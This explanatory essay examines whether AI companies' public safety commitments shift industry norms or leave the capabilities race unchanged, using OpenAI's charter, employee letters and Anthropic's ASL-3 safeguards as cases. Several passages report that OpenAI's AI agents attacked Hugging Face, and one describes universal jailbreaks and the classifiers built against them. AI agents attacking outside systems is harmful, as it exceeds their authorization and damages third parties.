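# Stated safety goals at AI companies: do they shift industry norms or leave the capabilities race unchanged?

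## What counts as a safety goal, and what counts as an effect

An explicit safety goal is an AI company's public statement that it intends to achieve a safety result, commit resources to safety, or respect a limit. Examples include promises to stop training at some danger point or to put more engineers on security. People who worry about advanced AI disagree about how much such statements matter. Some urge companies to make them, hoping that rivals will copy them and that outsiders can later use them to ask for more. Others expect them to change what companies say but very little of what they do, because competition decides how fast everyone builds.

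These companies make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and sell access to them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the field, and their competitors include Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Work on a model begins with pretraining, the slowest and most expensive stage, in which the model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. Pretraining produces a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who steals the weights has the model. Developers then train the model further, test it, release it and, increasingly, use it to help build the next one.

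All three leading AI companies had founders who worried about AI, as Scott Alexander recounted in 2022 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. A co-founder of DeepMind had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. OpenAI's founders launched it with warnings about the damage AI could do. Anthropic's founders were OpenAI safety researchers who wanted a more careful company. The three companies ended up competing anyway. Alexander wrote that AI policy people most fear a "race dynamic", in which firms that want to be first do the safety work a product needs to function but have little time for longer-term safety work. The capabilities race is this competition among developers to build more capable AI sooner than their rivals.

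Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, name profit, planned share listings and a White House that does not want to lose the American lead over China as pressures behind the race. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", a line that a critical blogger highlighted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A company that slows down alone expects to fall behind its competitors. A law binding every developer would remove that disadvantage, but Congress had passed none by early December 2026. A stated safety goal needs only the company's own consent, which is a large part of why people ask for one.

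### Four kinds of goal

The kinds of goal differ in how an outsider could tell that the company had broken its word. Nobody could tell with an aspiration, because it names a direction but not an amount, a date or who will judge it. For example, on 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would rather do without superintelligence than give up human control to get it, and they asked other leading developers to promise the same, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They suggested measuring the first threshold by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but they gave no figure. Altman called the proposal "a high-level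 idea" whose details would matter a lot, as quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*.

Outsiders can measure a pledge of resources if the company discloses the figures. The best-known example is OpenAI's 2023 promise to give a fifth of its computing power to a safety team called Superalignment. In November 2026, Anthropic said it was moving more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to security and alignment (the work of making a model do what its developers intend), according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. That number is hard to assess without knowing the size of the teams they left.

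An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a named capability, named safeguards must be in place before work continues. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gave an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. It concerns a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000, six months and no deep expertise. The commitment applies if a model could coach that person to a better than one-in-ten chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The company may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such coaching, and it must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to reach them. A company that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development as the warning signs appear.

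A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on severe risks from its most capable models, usually built from if-then commitments. In practice, these commitments are looser than a strict if-then rule. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as it stood in 2024, graded risks from low to critical and ruled out further development of any model that still scored critical after safeguards. Google DeepMind's 2024 policy named the dangerous capabilities but let the company choose safeguards case by case. According to *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), the three frameworks have the same basic structure, in which the company promises to test for dangerous capabilities during development and to add safeguards if it finds them. Because each company runs its own tests, it also decides whether the condition for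 adding safeguards has been met.

Many frameworks also need to address rivals that make no commitments. Karnofsky suggested an escape clause, which lets a company relax its commitment, typically if a rival proceeds without similar safeguards. He thought it unlikely that anyone would need one soon.

The last type is the public target on which the company grades itself, such as the safety roadmaps Anthropic began to publish in 2026. In November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to raise its security and alignment standards first. UA.News reported that Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic itself makes that judgment. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins.

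Some goals don't fit neatly into one type. Anthropic also said that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into more capable ones, though it may use it for safety research. The rule has the form of an if-then commitment, but its trigger is the end of a training run, whatever the model can do. The company alone decides which research counts as safety research.

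### Who asks, and what they can offer or threaten

Encouraging companies to state safety goals matters only if a company that broke its goal would lose reputation, staff or customers, or face legal penalties. Each group that asks for goals controls a different part of these consequences.

Researchers help draft companies' safety policies. Karnofsky worked on early versions with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and privately encouraged companies to adopt them. METR also suggested wording for escape clauses. Researchers can also give or withhold approval. One day after Anthropic announced its delay, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the accompanying essay a step in the right direction, then asked for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. Campaigners compare companies' safety plans, which embarrasses a company without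 a plan mainly when its competitors have one. The Future of Life Institute publishes such comparisons, and its reviewers reported in *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) that they had found no explicit strategy at OpenAI for keeping control of AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

Employees probably have the most leverage over AI companies, since few people can do the work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that when a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He calls the general pattern, in which companies try to match or exceed each other's safety measures, a race to the top. Amodei is not a neutral source on his own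 recruiting, and Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, cautions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Employees can also draw attention by resigning. The September 2026 calls for a slowdown came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning.

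Governments can ask questions in hearings, reward companies that adopt frameworks and, ultimately, legislate. At a government summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to write frameworks. But the threat of legislation is weaker when a government is less willing to legislate, and Huamani and Chan count pushback from President Trump among the obstacles to a slowdown.

Rival companies can reciprocate each other's commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and called on governments to require the same of everyone else. But he wanted the other companies in democratic countries to join an agreed limit on the speed of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle.

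This pressure affects some companies more than others. Alexander worried in 2022 that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most harm to those most capable of feeling shame, and so give the lead to developers who care less.

### Two predictions at four levels

A safety goal may affect companies' statements, their actions, binding rules and the pace of the capabilities race. An effect at one of these four levels does not imply an effect at the next.

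The wedge argument is that a modest stated goal makes it easier to press later demands for stronger safety. Once several companies have adopted a practice, it can become a norm, meaning that companies in the industry expect it of one another and are criticized for breaking it. Legislators then have a tested text to work from. The no-effect argument is that stated goals leave the capabilities race unchanged because companies lose more by keeping them than by breaking them. On this view, much of what follows a pledge is safety-washing, or presenting a company as safer than its practice warrants.

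| Level of effect | What wedge supporters expect | What no-effect supporters expect |
|---|---|---|
| Company statements | Rivals issue goals too, and the wording gets more specific | Rivals issue goals too, and the wording stays vague or acquires escape clauses |
| Company practice | Staff, computing power and release dates shift, at real cost | Companies do what already suited them |
| Binding rules | Legislators borrow the companies' text and add penalties | Legislators pass nothing, or write existing practice into law |
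| Pace of the race | Powerful models arrive later than they otherwise would | Powerful models arrive on the same schedule, because rivals fill any gap |

Companies' safety statements are a poor test of whether stated goals shift industry norms or leave the capabilities race unchanged, because proponents of both views expect many such statements. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. This was startling, but it is consistent with either view. Only the wording of statements over several rounds could show which view is right.

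Evidence lower in the table can count against either argument. The wedge argument would be less plausible if companies weakened their goals and lost neither staff nor customers, if lawmakers cited voluntary pledges as a reason to leave the industry alone, or if critics kept asking for more and companies kept refusing. Lifland's demand for a pause shows that a pledge can prompt a larger request, but the wedge argument also requires that the larger request become easier to win. Evidence against the no-effect argument would include a company holding back a profitable model because of a stated goal while its competitors ship theirs, or a law with penalties that took its substance from a voluntary framework and made companies do something they had avoided.

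The wedge argument is hard to test because its supporters can always say that the payoff is still to come. Karnofsky, writing in 2024, did give rough dates. He imagined one to two years of voluntary commitments, then formal standards and outside audits, with regulation possible after about two years, around the end of 2026. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after the September statements. Eleven weeks is a short time for a legislature, so this is weak evidence against the wedge argument. Another two years without new laws or real enforcement would make it stronger.

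The camps disagree less about the pace of the race than their names suggest. Karnofsky wrote that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, conceded in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that AI-accelerated development demands more than voluntary commitments. If the people who promote and sign pledges accept that pledges alone will not slow the race, the remaining question is whether pledges make binding rules more likely. A safety goal could also speed up the race by helping to justify staying ahead, an outcome that neither column covers. Amodei admits that a race to the top works better for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic draws its competitors into both the race to the top and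 the capabilities race.

### Goals a company would have pursued anyway

A company that states a safety goal and meets it might have done the same without stating it. Because of this counterfactual problem, adoption alone proves little about whether the statement had an effect. For example, Mowshowitz argues that the major companies already test their models before release and would be "insane" not to, so a promise to test mostly describes what they already do.

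Timing can also mislead. The September statements can't have started the talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a standards body to test models before release, because those talks were already under way. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) noted this from CNN's reporting, and traced the talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive. Companies may also change course together because the same event frightened them all, which makes it hard to say that any of them followed another's pledge. In July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Amodei gave that incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

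Better evidence comes from cases where a company's safety goal conflicts with its interests, though these cases are rarely clear-cut. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work on its models, days after Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Altman tied the pause to an old promise, saying "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety. OpenAI accepted a delay that its main rival had declined, and cited its own commitment, which counts against the argument that stated goals have no effect. But OpenAI's agents had broken into another company the month before, so it had reasons to pause regardless of its promise.

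Anthropic's pretraining delay avoids that confusion, since Amodei says no safety incident prompted it, but it raises others. Tech Trenches found that the delay was already disclosed in the prospectus of 26 October, five weeks before the essay that made it news, so the November announcement cannot have caused it, although the September one might have. The reason given in the prospectus was to protect the weights from theft. Theft would endanger the public, but it would also deprive Anthropic of its most valuable property, which even a company with no safety goals would want to protect.

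## How a modest goal could be used to demand more later

The wedge argument is mostly about what other people do after a company puts a goal in writing, perhaps to please recruits or quiet critics. Employees who want more caution can quote their employer in meetings, and outsiders can compare the company's behavior with its words and publish the discrepancies. Then someone asks for more, such as a number, a date, or an outside judge. The company either agrees, which gives everyone a stronger text to quote next time, or refuses and is worse off for it.

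This sequence can fail at any step. Employees may not want to quote the goal, its wording may be too vague to measure anything against, and the company may lose nothing by refusing. Psychologists, political scientists and management scholars have each studied part of the sequence, though not at AI companies.

### From small requests to large ones

Salespeople have long believed that people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one later. The psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested this foot-in-the-door technique in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). They telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked them a few questions about the soap they used. A few days later they asked these women, and others they had not called before, to let five or six men spend two hours going through their cupboards and listing every household product. Of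 the women who had answered the soap questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received no earlier call.

In another experiment, Freedman and Fraser went door to door asking residents for small favors, such as displaying a tiny sign about safe driving or signing a petition to keep California beautiful. Two weeks later, a different person asked to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. Of the residents nobody had visited before, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had accepted the tiny safe-driving sign. Nearly half agreed after one of the other small favors, even when it was on an unrelated subject. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who do a small favor start to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

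The telephone experiment gives the wedge argument less support when people have only agreed to the small request. Some of the women agreed to answer the soap questions, but the researchers never asked them. A third of these women later accepted the visit, which is too close to 22% to rule out chance with 36 women in each group. A company that has stated a goal is in a similar position, since it has agreed to something but not yet done it. Later experiments also found a weaker effect, on average, than this famous one. Beaman and colleagues pooled them in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (1983) and found a small average effect, with nearly half of the studies showing no effect or the opposite one.

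A large company is a poor match for a Palo Alto householder. It has no single self-image, and the managers who agreed to the first request may have left before the second. An AI company that pauses may also lose its lead, whereas the householders risked only a lost afternoon or an ugly lawn. The finding probably applies better to individual founders and researchers, some of whom think of themselves as the careful ones.

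Frank Schimmelfennig's *The Community Trap* (2001) explains why the European Union agreed to admit the countries of Central and Eastern Europe, even though several members expected to lose subsidies and influence and had enough bargaining power to refuse. Western European governments had spent decades describing their community as a home for all of Europe's democracies. Supporters of enlargement quoted this back at the reluctant members, who could not object openly without looking like hypocrites, and gave way. Schimmelfennig calls this rhetorical entrapment, and it doesn't depend on self-image. A government endorses a principle while it has little to lose, then finds the principle embarrassing to oppose when following it requires sacrifice.

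This carries over to companies better, because companies also have reputations. But the European governments belonged to a lasting organization, met constantly and accepted the same standard of good behavior. An AI company has to satisfy both researchers who care about safety and investors who mostly care about growth, and a charge of hypocrisy may embarrass it only in front of the researchers. The reluctant governments also limited the immediate effects with long transition periods for farm payments and migrant workers. A company could similarly agree to a demand in principle and put off the expensive part.

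Management scholars have studied how public commitments affect large firms. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen argue that announcing ideals a company has not reached can help it improve, because employees and critics hold managers to their words. They worry that if critics punish every gap between words and deeds, companies will say less. Their case is largely theoretical. In *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (2012), Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert studied a real case, the Equator Principles, a voluntary set of environmental and social rules for banks that finance dams, pipelines and similar projects. They argue that banks that signed partly for appearances became more committed as people inside and outside kept invoking the rules. Of all this research, the study of banks is the closest match to AI companies, which are also large,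 competing firms. But a bank that turns down a pipeline can soon finance another project, while an AI company that skips a generation of models would probably find it harder to make up for the lost opportunity.

### OpenAI's 2023 statement and its charter clause

In February 2023, three months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI set out its intentions in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It said it was becoming "increasingly cautious" and would act as if the risks were existential. It thought efforts like its own should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. It also said the most advanced developers might at some point have to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models, and that agreeing "to slow down at critical junctures" would probably be important. OpenAI cited its own structure as a reason to trust it. A nonprofit could override its commercial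 interests, a cap limited what shareholders could earn, and its Charter contained a promise about rivals.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

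In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander began his response by imagining a similar statement on climate change from ExxonMobil. The company says it has listened to the leading environmentalists and will do everything they ask once climate change becomes a real threat, but will keep selling oil until then. An environmentalist might appreciate the tone but still wonder whether the threat begins at a single moment, whether that moment has already passed, and whether a company that profits from waiting would ever notice it.

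Alexander found the promise more believable from OpenAI than from an oil company, because AI might be harmless up to some point and dangerous after it. The best defense he could construct for OpenAI was that careful developers with a two-year lead should save it for the end, when safety researchers can study models that resemble the dangerous ones. He answered that nobody had managed to keep such a lead. Within months of OpenAI's language models, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones, so everyone had moved forward together and safety researchers had less time. OpenAI also argued that gradual releases let society adapt, but Alexander pointed out that the company was planning GPT-4 before anyone had adapted to ChatGPT.

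Alexander advised critics to accept the statement anyway. He said they should thank OpenAI, offer to help make its promises real and hold it to them, but stay prepared for betrayal. On this narrow point, he wrote, "we should take the W" (accept the win). His post is a good test of the wedge argument because he already had a follow-up demand. He wanted to know who would judge whether a rival had a better-than-even chance, what would count as AGI, and which projects were safety-conscious enough. He asked for firmer "trigger-action plans", written with outside experts if necessary, so that OpenAI could not change its criteria later. He compared this to ExxonMobil making a legally binding promise to change course at exactly 1.5 degrees of warming. He also set himself a reminder to check on progress in March 2024.

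OpenAI appears never to have supplied the triggers. In August 2026 its website still carried the Charter with the original loose wording. The clause had nearly disappeared before then. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new corporate structure without mentioning the Charter. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee, the attorneys general of California and Delaware extracted 20 concessions before agreeing not to object. One concession required the new company to adopt the Charter, and a lawyer in the Delaware office called this "one of the key concessions".

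This is a limited success for the wedge argument. Officials demanded that OpenAI stand by a seven-year-old promise, and it agreed. Unlike Alexander, they had the legal power to obstruct a deal that OpenAI wanted. But they preserved the promise without strengthening it. Not For Private Gain notes that the clause would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and it isn't. The group was still asking OpenAI how it would put the clause into practice.

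Six months later, Altman (2026) published *Our principles*, a new list with no promise to help a rival. He wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman did not say whether the new list replaced the Charter, although he promised in the same post to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles change.

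| What OpenAI pointed to in February 2023 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Promise to assist a safety-conscious rival | Still in the Charter, with the same loose trigger, but missing from the 2026 principles |
| Cap on shareholders' returns | OpenAI removed it in the 2025 restructuring |
| Nonprofit able to override commercial interests | The nonprofit kept approval over safety and security decisions and the power to appoint and remove directors, but lost day-to-day control |
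| Possible limits on the growth of computing power | Developers have agreed on no such limit |

OpenAI set firmer triggers for halting its own work in its Preparedness Framework of December 2023. These went some way toward the public standards for stopping a training run that it had called important in February. Pressure over the February statement may have helped, but researchers were urging the same on every leading company, and Anthropic had acted first. OpenAI did not change the clause that might one day require it to give up the race.

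The difference in wording mattered in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the framework's "critical" threshold, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had not confirmed that at the time, but the experts could at least ask whether the company had reached a named threshold. Nobody could do that with the Charter, because OpenAI had never said who decides when a rival is close enough or careful enough.

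### The employee letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of several competing AI companies published a short open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to slow automated AI research. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). A saved copy of the list has 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

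The letter's signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause. The Decoder noted that the signatories disagreed, as their comments on the letter show. One OpenAI employee feared every future without a negotiated slowdown soon, while a Google researcher warned that a careless attempt to control the pace could do more harm than good.

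Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Anthropic cited its own research on AI systems that help build their successors. OpenAI said the world might eventually need to control the pace of AI progress, and that it hoped to help the government and other companies develop ways to do so. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

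Earlier goals probably made the letter easier to sign, because an employer would have trouble objecting to a letter so close to its own stated position. Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, began his comment by citing the company's position that people should stay in control of AI and that democratic processes should decide its pace. He then asked for more openness about how companies train frontier models and use them internally. This is the wedge argument used from inside a company. The companies had also made similar proposals before they endorsed the letter. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, from 2023, suggested that developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. Axios reports that on 4 June, before the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic called for a coordinated pause mechanism.

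Employees can also ask their own company to adopt a limit that a rival has set. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter calling for limits on military AI after Anthropic rejected an arrangement with the government, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signers said they wanted "shared understanding and solidarity" so that officials could not play the companies off against one another.

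Fear could also explain the July letter. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack only a week earlier, and many people might have signed without any company statement to cite. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a rough calculation that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. These rates don't settle which explanation is right, because Anthropic has made safety goals more central to its identity than the other two companies have, but it also attracts people who were worried before they arrived.

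A bigger difficulty is that the 2026 letter was no firmer than what OpenAI had volunteered in 2023, when it was already discussing limits on computing power and on the growth of capabilities. In the letter, more than a thousand employees asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, accused them of "softpedaling". He objected that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean either today's security failures or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought this was right, because fewer people would have signed a blunter letter. More people and companies were now behind the demand, which helps to build a norm. But the letter put little pressure on OpenAI, because it was addressed to Washington and OpenAI had helped write it.

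Firmer demands followed. On 4 September, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies themselves to coordinate, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They borrowed the employees' phrase about pacing the frontier and said such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Two days later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had signed in July, published an essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026). He argued that no company should keep scaling at maximum speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Later that month OpenAI asked governments to establish "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". These would apply to every company, whereas Alexander had asked OpenAI to write triggers for when it would step aside itself.

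These demands used language from the employee letter, but the letter may not have caused them. The lawmakers said they were acting because of the recent behavior of AI models, which they called a warning shot.

### When a statement satisfies the critics

A small good deed can also have the opposite effect. Psychologists call this moral licensing, the tendency of people who have behaved well to feel freer to behave badly afterward. In *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001), Monin and Miller found that participants who had been given a chance to reject sexist statements were then more willing to say that a job suited a man better. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg combined 91 such studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (2015) and found a modest effect, about a third of a standard deviation. Kuper and Bott reanalyzed the evidence in 2019 to account for unpublished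 studies that found no effect, and their estimates ranged from roughly zero to about half that size.

The laboratory evidence is weak for both moral licensing and the foot-in-the-door technique, and neither supports a confident prediction about a company. In *License to Ill* (2013), Ormiston and Wong studied 49 large American firms and found that those with a better record of social responsibility later behaved more irresponsibly. But the sample is small, and something else about the firms could explain the pattern.

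The more worrying evidence for wedge supporters is that a small concession can make activists ask for less, when the wedge argument relies on them to ask for more. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz described voluntary environmental programs to voters, activists and government officials, then asked what regulation they wanted. Even fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules, especially when every company in the industry took part. These survey experiments cannot show whether activists would stay satisfied for years while a company broke its word.

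A company can exploit this by safety-washing, without having to lie. Nils Brunsson argued in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) that organizations facing incompatible demands often satisfy some people with talk and others with action. An AI company might give safety statements to worried researchers and faster models to investors.

OpenAI's record partly fits this pattern. Its 2023 statement reassured people, and VentureBeat's *Am I the only one who found Open AI's latest blog post* quoted one who thanked Altman and wanted "more reassurance like this". The reassurance rested partly on the profit cap and the nonprofit's control, but OpenAI later removed the cap and reduced the control. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. These changes don't prove that anyone at OpenAI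 was insincere in 2023. Critics also kept objecting. Alexander criticized the statement in the same post in which he accepted it, and the advocates behind Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring for months.

### What favors each outcome

The OpenAI cases suggest that leverage matters more than the quality of the argument. The attorneys general won back the charter clause because OpenAI wanted something from them, while Alexander asked better questions about the same clause and got no answer. Employees also have leverage, but in July 2026 they used it for a request to Washington that their employers supported. The wedge argument would have more predictive power if enough employees made a specific demand of their own company and were prepared to leave over it.

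Precise wording helps people without leverage show that a company must now act on its promise. But it also makes the promise harder to keep, so companies have a reason to avoid precise wording or to rewrite the text later, as Anthropic did when it loosened its policy in 2026.

How far critics can build on a modest safety goal probably depends on how much the company would have to give up to meet the next demand. OpenAI published safety tests and thresholds, which let it keep competing, but it did not define the terms on which it would help a rival. A critic who asks for slightly more each time may succeed until the next request would make the company lose its lead. At that point, its earlier concessions may give it little reason to agree unless its rivals make the same concession.

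People who hope to use a modest goal to demand more later want rival companies to adopt it too, but that could weaken the push for stronger rules. In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, industry-wide participation did the most to satisfy the people asking for such rules.

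## What a stated goal changes inside the company

A stated goal can also change a company without outside pressure if managers turn it into work that employees have to do, for example by making it a condition for launching a model or by giving it a budget, a team or a deadline. Somebody then has to meet the goal or explain why they haven't. Anthropic (2026), looking back on two and a half years of its safety policy, calls this an internal "forcing function", something that makes people deal with a problem they might otherwise put off.

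Safety work is easy to put off in a large company because it depends on people with other priorities. Suppose a company wants a filter that stops its chatbot from helping with weapons. Researchers have to build it, engineers have to fit it into the product and keep it cheap to run, and someone has to answer customers whose harmless questions it blocks. Partners who sell the model on their own platforms have to run the filter too. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy, wrote a year later that such projects often end in weak protection because some people make them a priority and others don't. When everyone knows the leadership has publicly committed to the goal, an employee can object to a plan that endangers it and take the objection to senior managers. Karnofsky thinks this did more to motivate people at Anthropic than the threat of having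 to stop training models.

### The classifiers Anthropic built for ASL-3

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 matched dangerous capabilities with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly undefined. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic then had to protect the model's weights from most thieves and make the model hard to misuse, even for someone who kept trying.

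Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company tried to meet the second requirement. Because making such a weapon takes a long time and many questions, Anthropic worried less about a single leaked answer than about a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets around a model's safeguards. The main defense was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Anthropic described which uses it prohibited, which were related to weapons but might be acceptable, and which were clearly harmless. It then generated artificial conversations of each kind and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks and let vetted organizations apply for exemptions.

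Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold to do without these safeguards, but it expected later models to come close, so it decided to have the safeguards ready for its next frontier model. In May 2025 it released that model, Claude Opus 4, under ASL-3, while the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards, but it explained at the time that its policy required them for any model it could not show to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

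This is probably the best evidence that a stated goal can change what a company does. Karnofsky says Anthropic made its models harder to jailbreak than it would have without something very much like the policy, and that researchers gave the classifiers priority largely because of it. He has a stake in the claim, since he helped invent such policies and was arguing that public goals can motivate people even without a threat to stop work. But he also says he is unsure the result justified the effort, and he spends much of the same essay on the policy's failures, which makes his account more credible. Anthropic also had other reasons to build the classifiers, since a terrorist attack planned with Claude's help would be a disaster for the company with or without a policy.

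The policy also seems to have influenced decisions after the launch. Anthropic wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. According to Karnofsky, when employees later considered loosening the classifiers or granting an exemption, someone often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

Anthropic reported that meeting the goal brought a "moderate" increase in computing costs and blocked some legitimate requests, and later described the overall cost to its operations as reasonable. The classifiers show that a public goal can push a company into useful work that it can afford while still launching its model, but not what happens when the goal and the launch conflict.

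### A security standard with two readings

The results were more mixed for the other half of ASL-3, which was meant to prevent theft of the weights. Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It also limited how fast data could leave the computers that hold them. Because the weights are so large, this limit slows copying enough to give the company time to notice a theft. For example, copying a terabyte of weights at one megabyte per second would take more than eleven days.

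Karnofsky believes the policy succeeded in getting Anthropic to build up its security faster. He is less sure about the emphasis on model weights and on limiting outbound data. These were reasonable projects, but he worries that they took attention from what he calls the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against all sorts of attacks. Anthropic said in 2025 that limiting outbound data had also forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems and had made attacks easier to detect.

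Employees also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought that even a technically sophisticated colleague with authorized access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover such insiders, and he says Anthropic probably meets this easier version even without the limits on outbound data.

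### The incentive not to declare a threshold

Anthropic decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold, and it also bears the consequences. The consequences of reaching ASL-3 were manageable. The next levels would have required protection against government-backed hackers, and in early 2026 Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

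He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, or that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could have badly damaged the company, and he thought the public would gain little from it. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he says he felt the pressure himself.

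Ambiguous evidence makes this pressure harder to resist. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't prove that a model could help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A company can therefore avoid an unwelcome conclusion without lying, by asking for better evidence.

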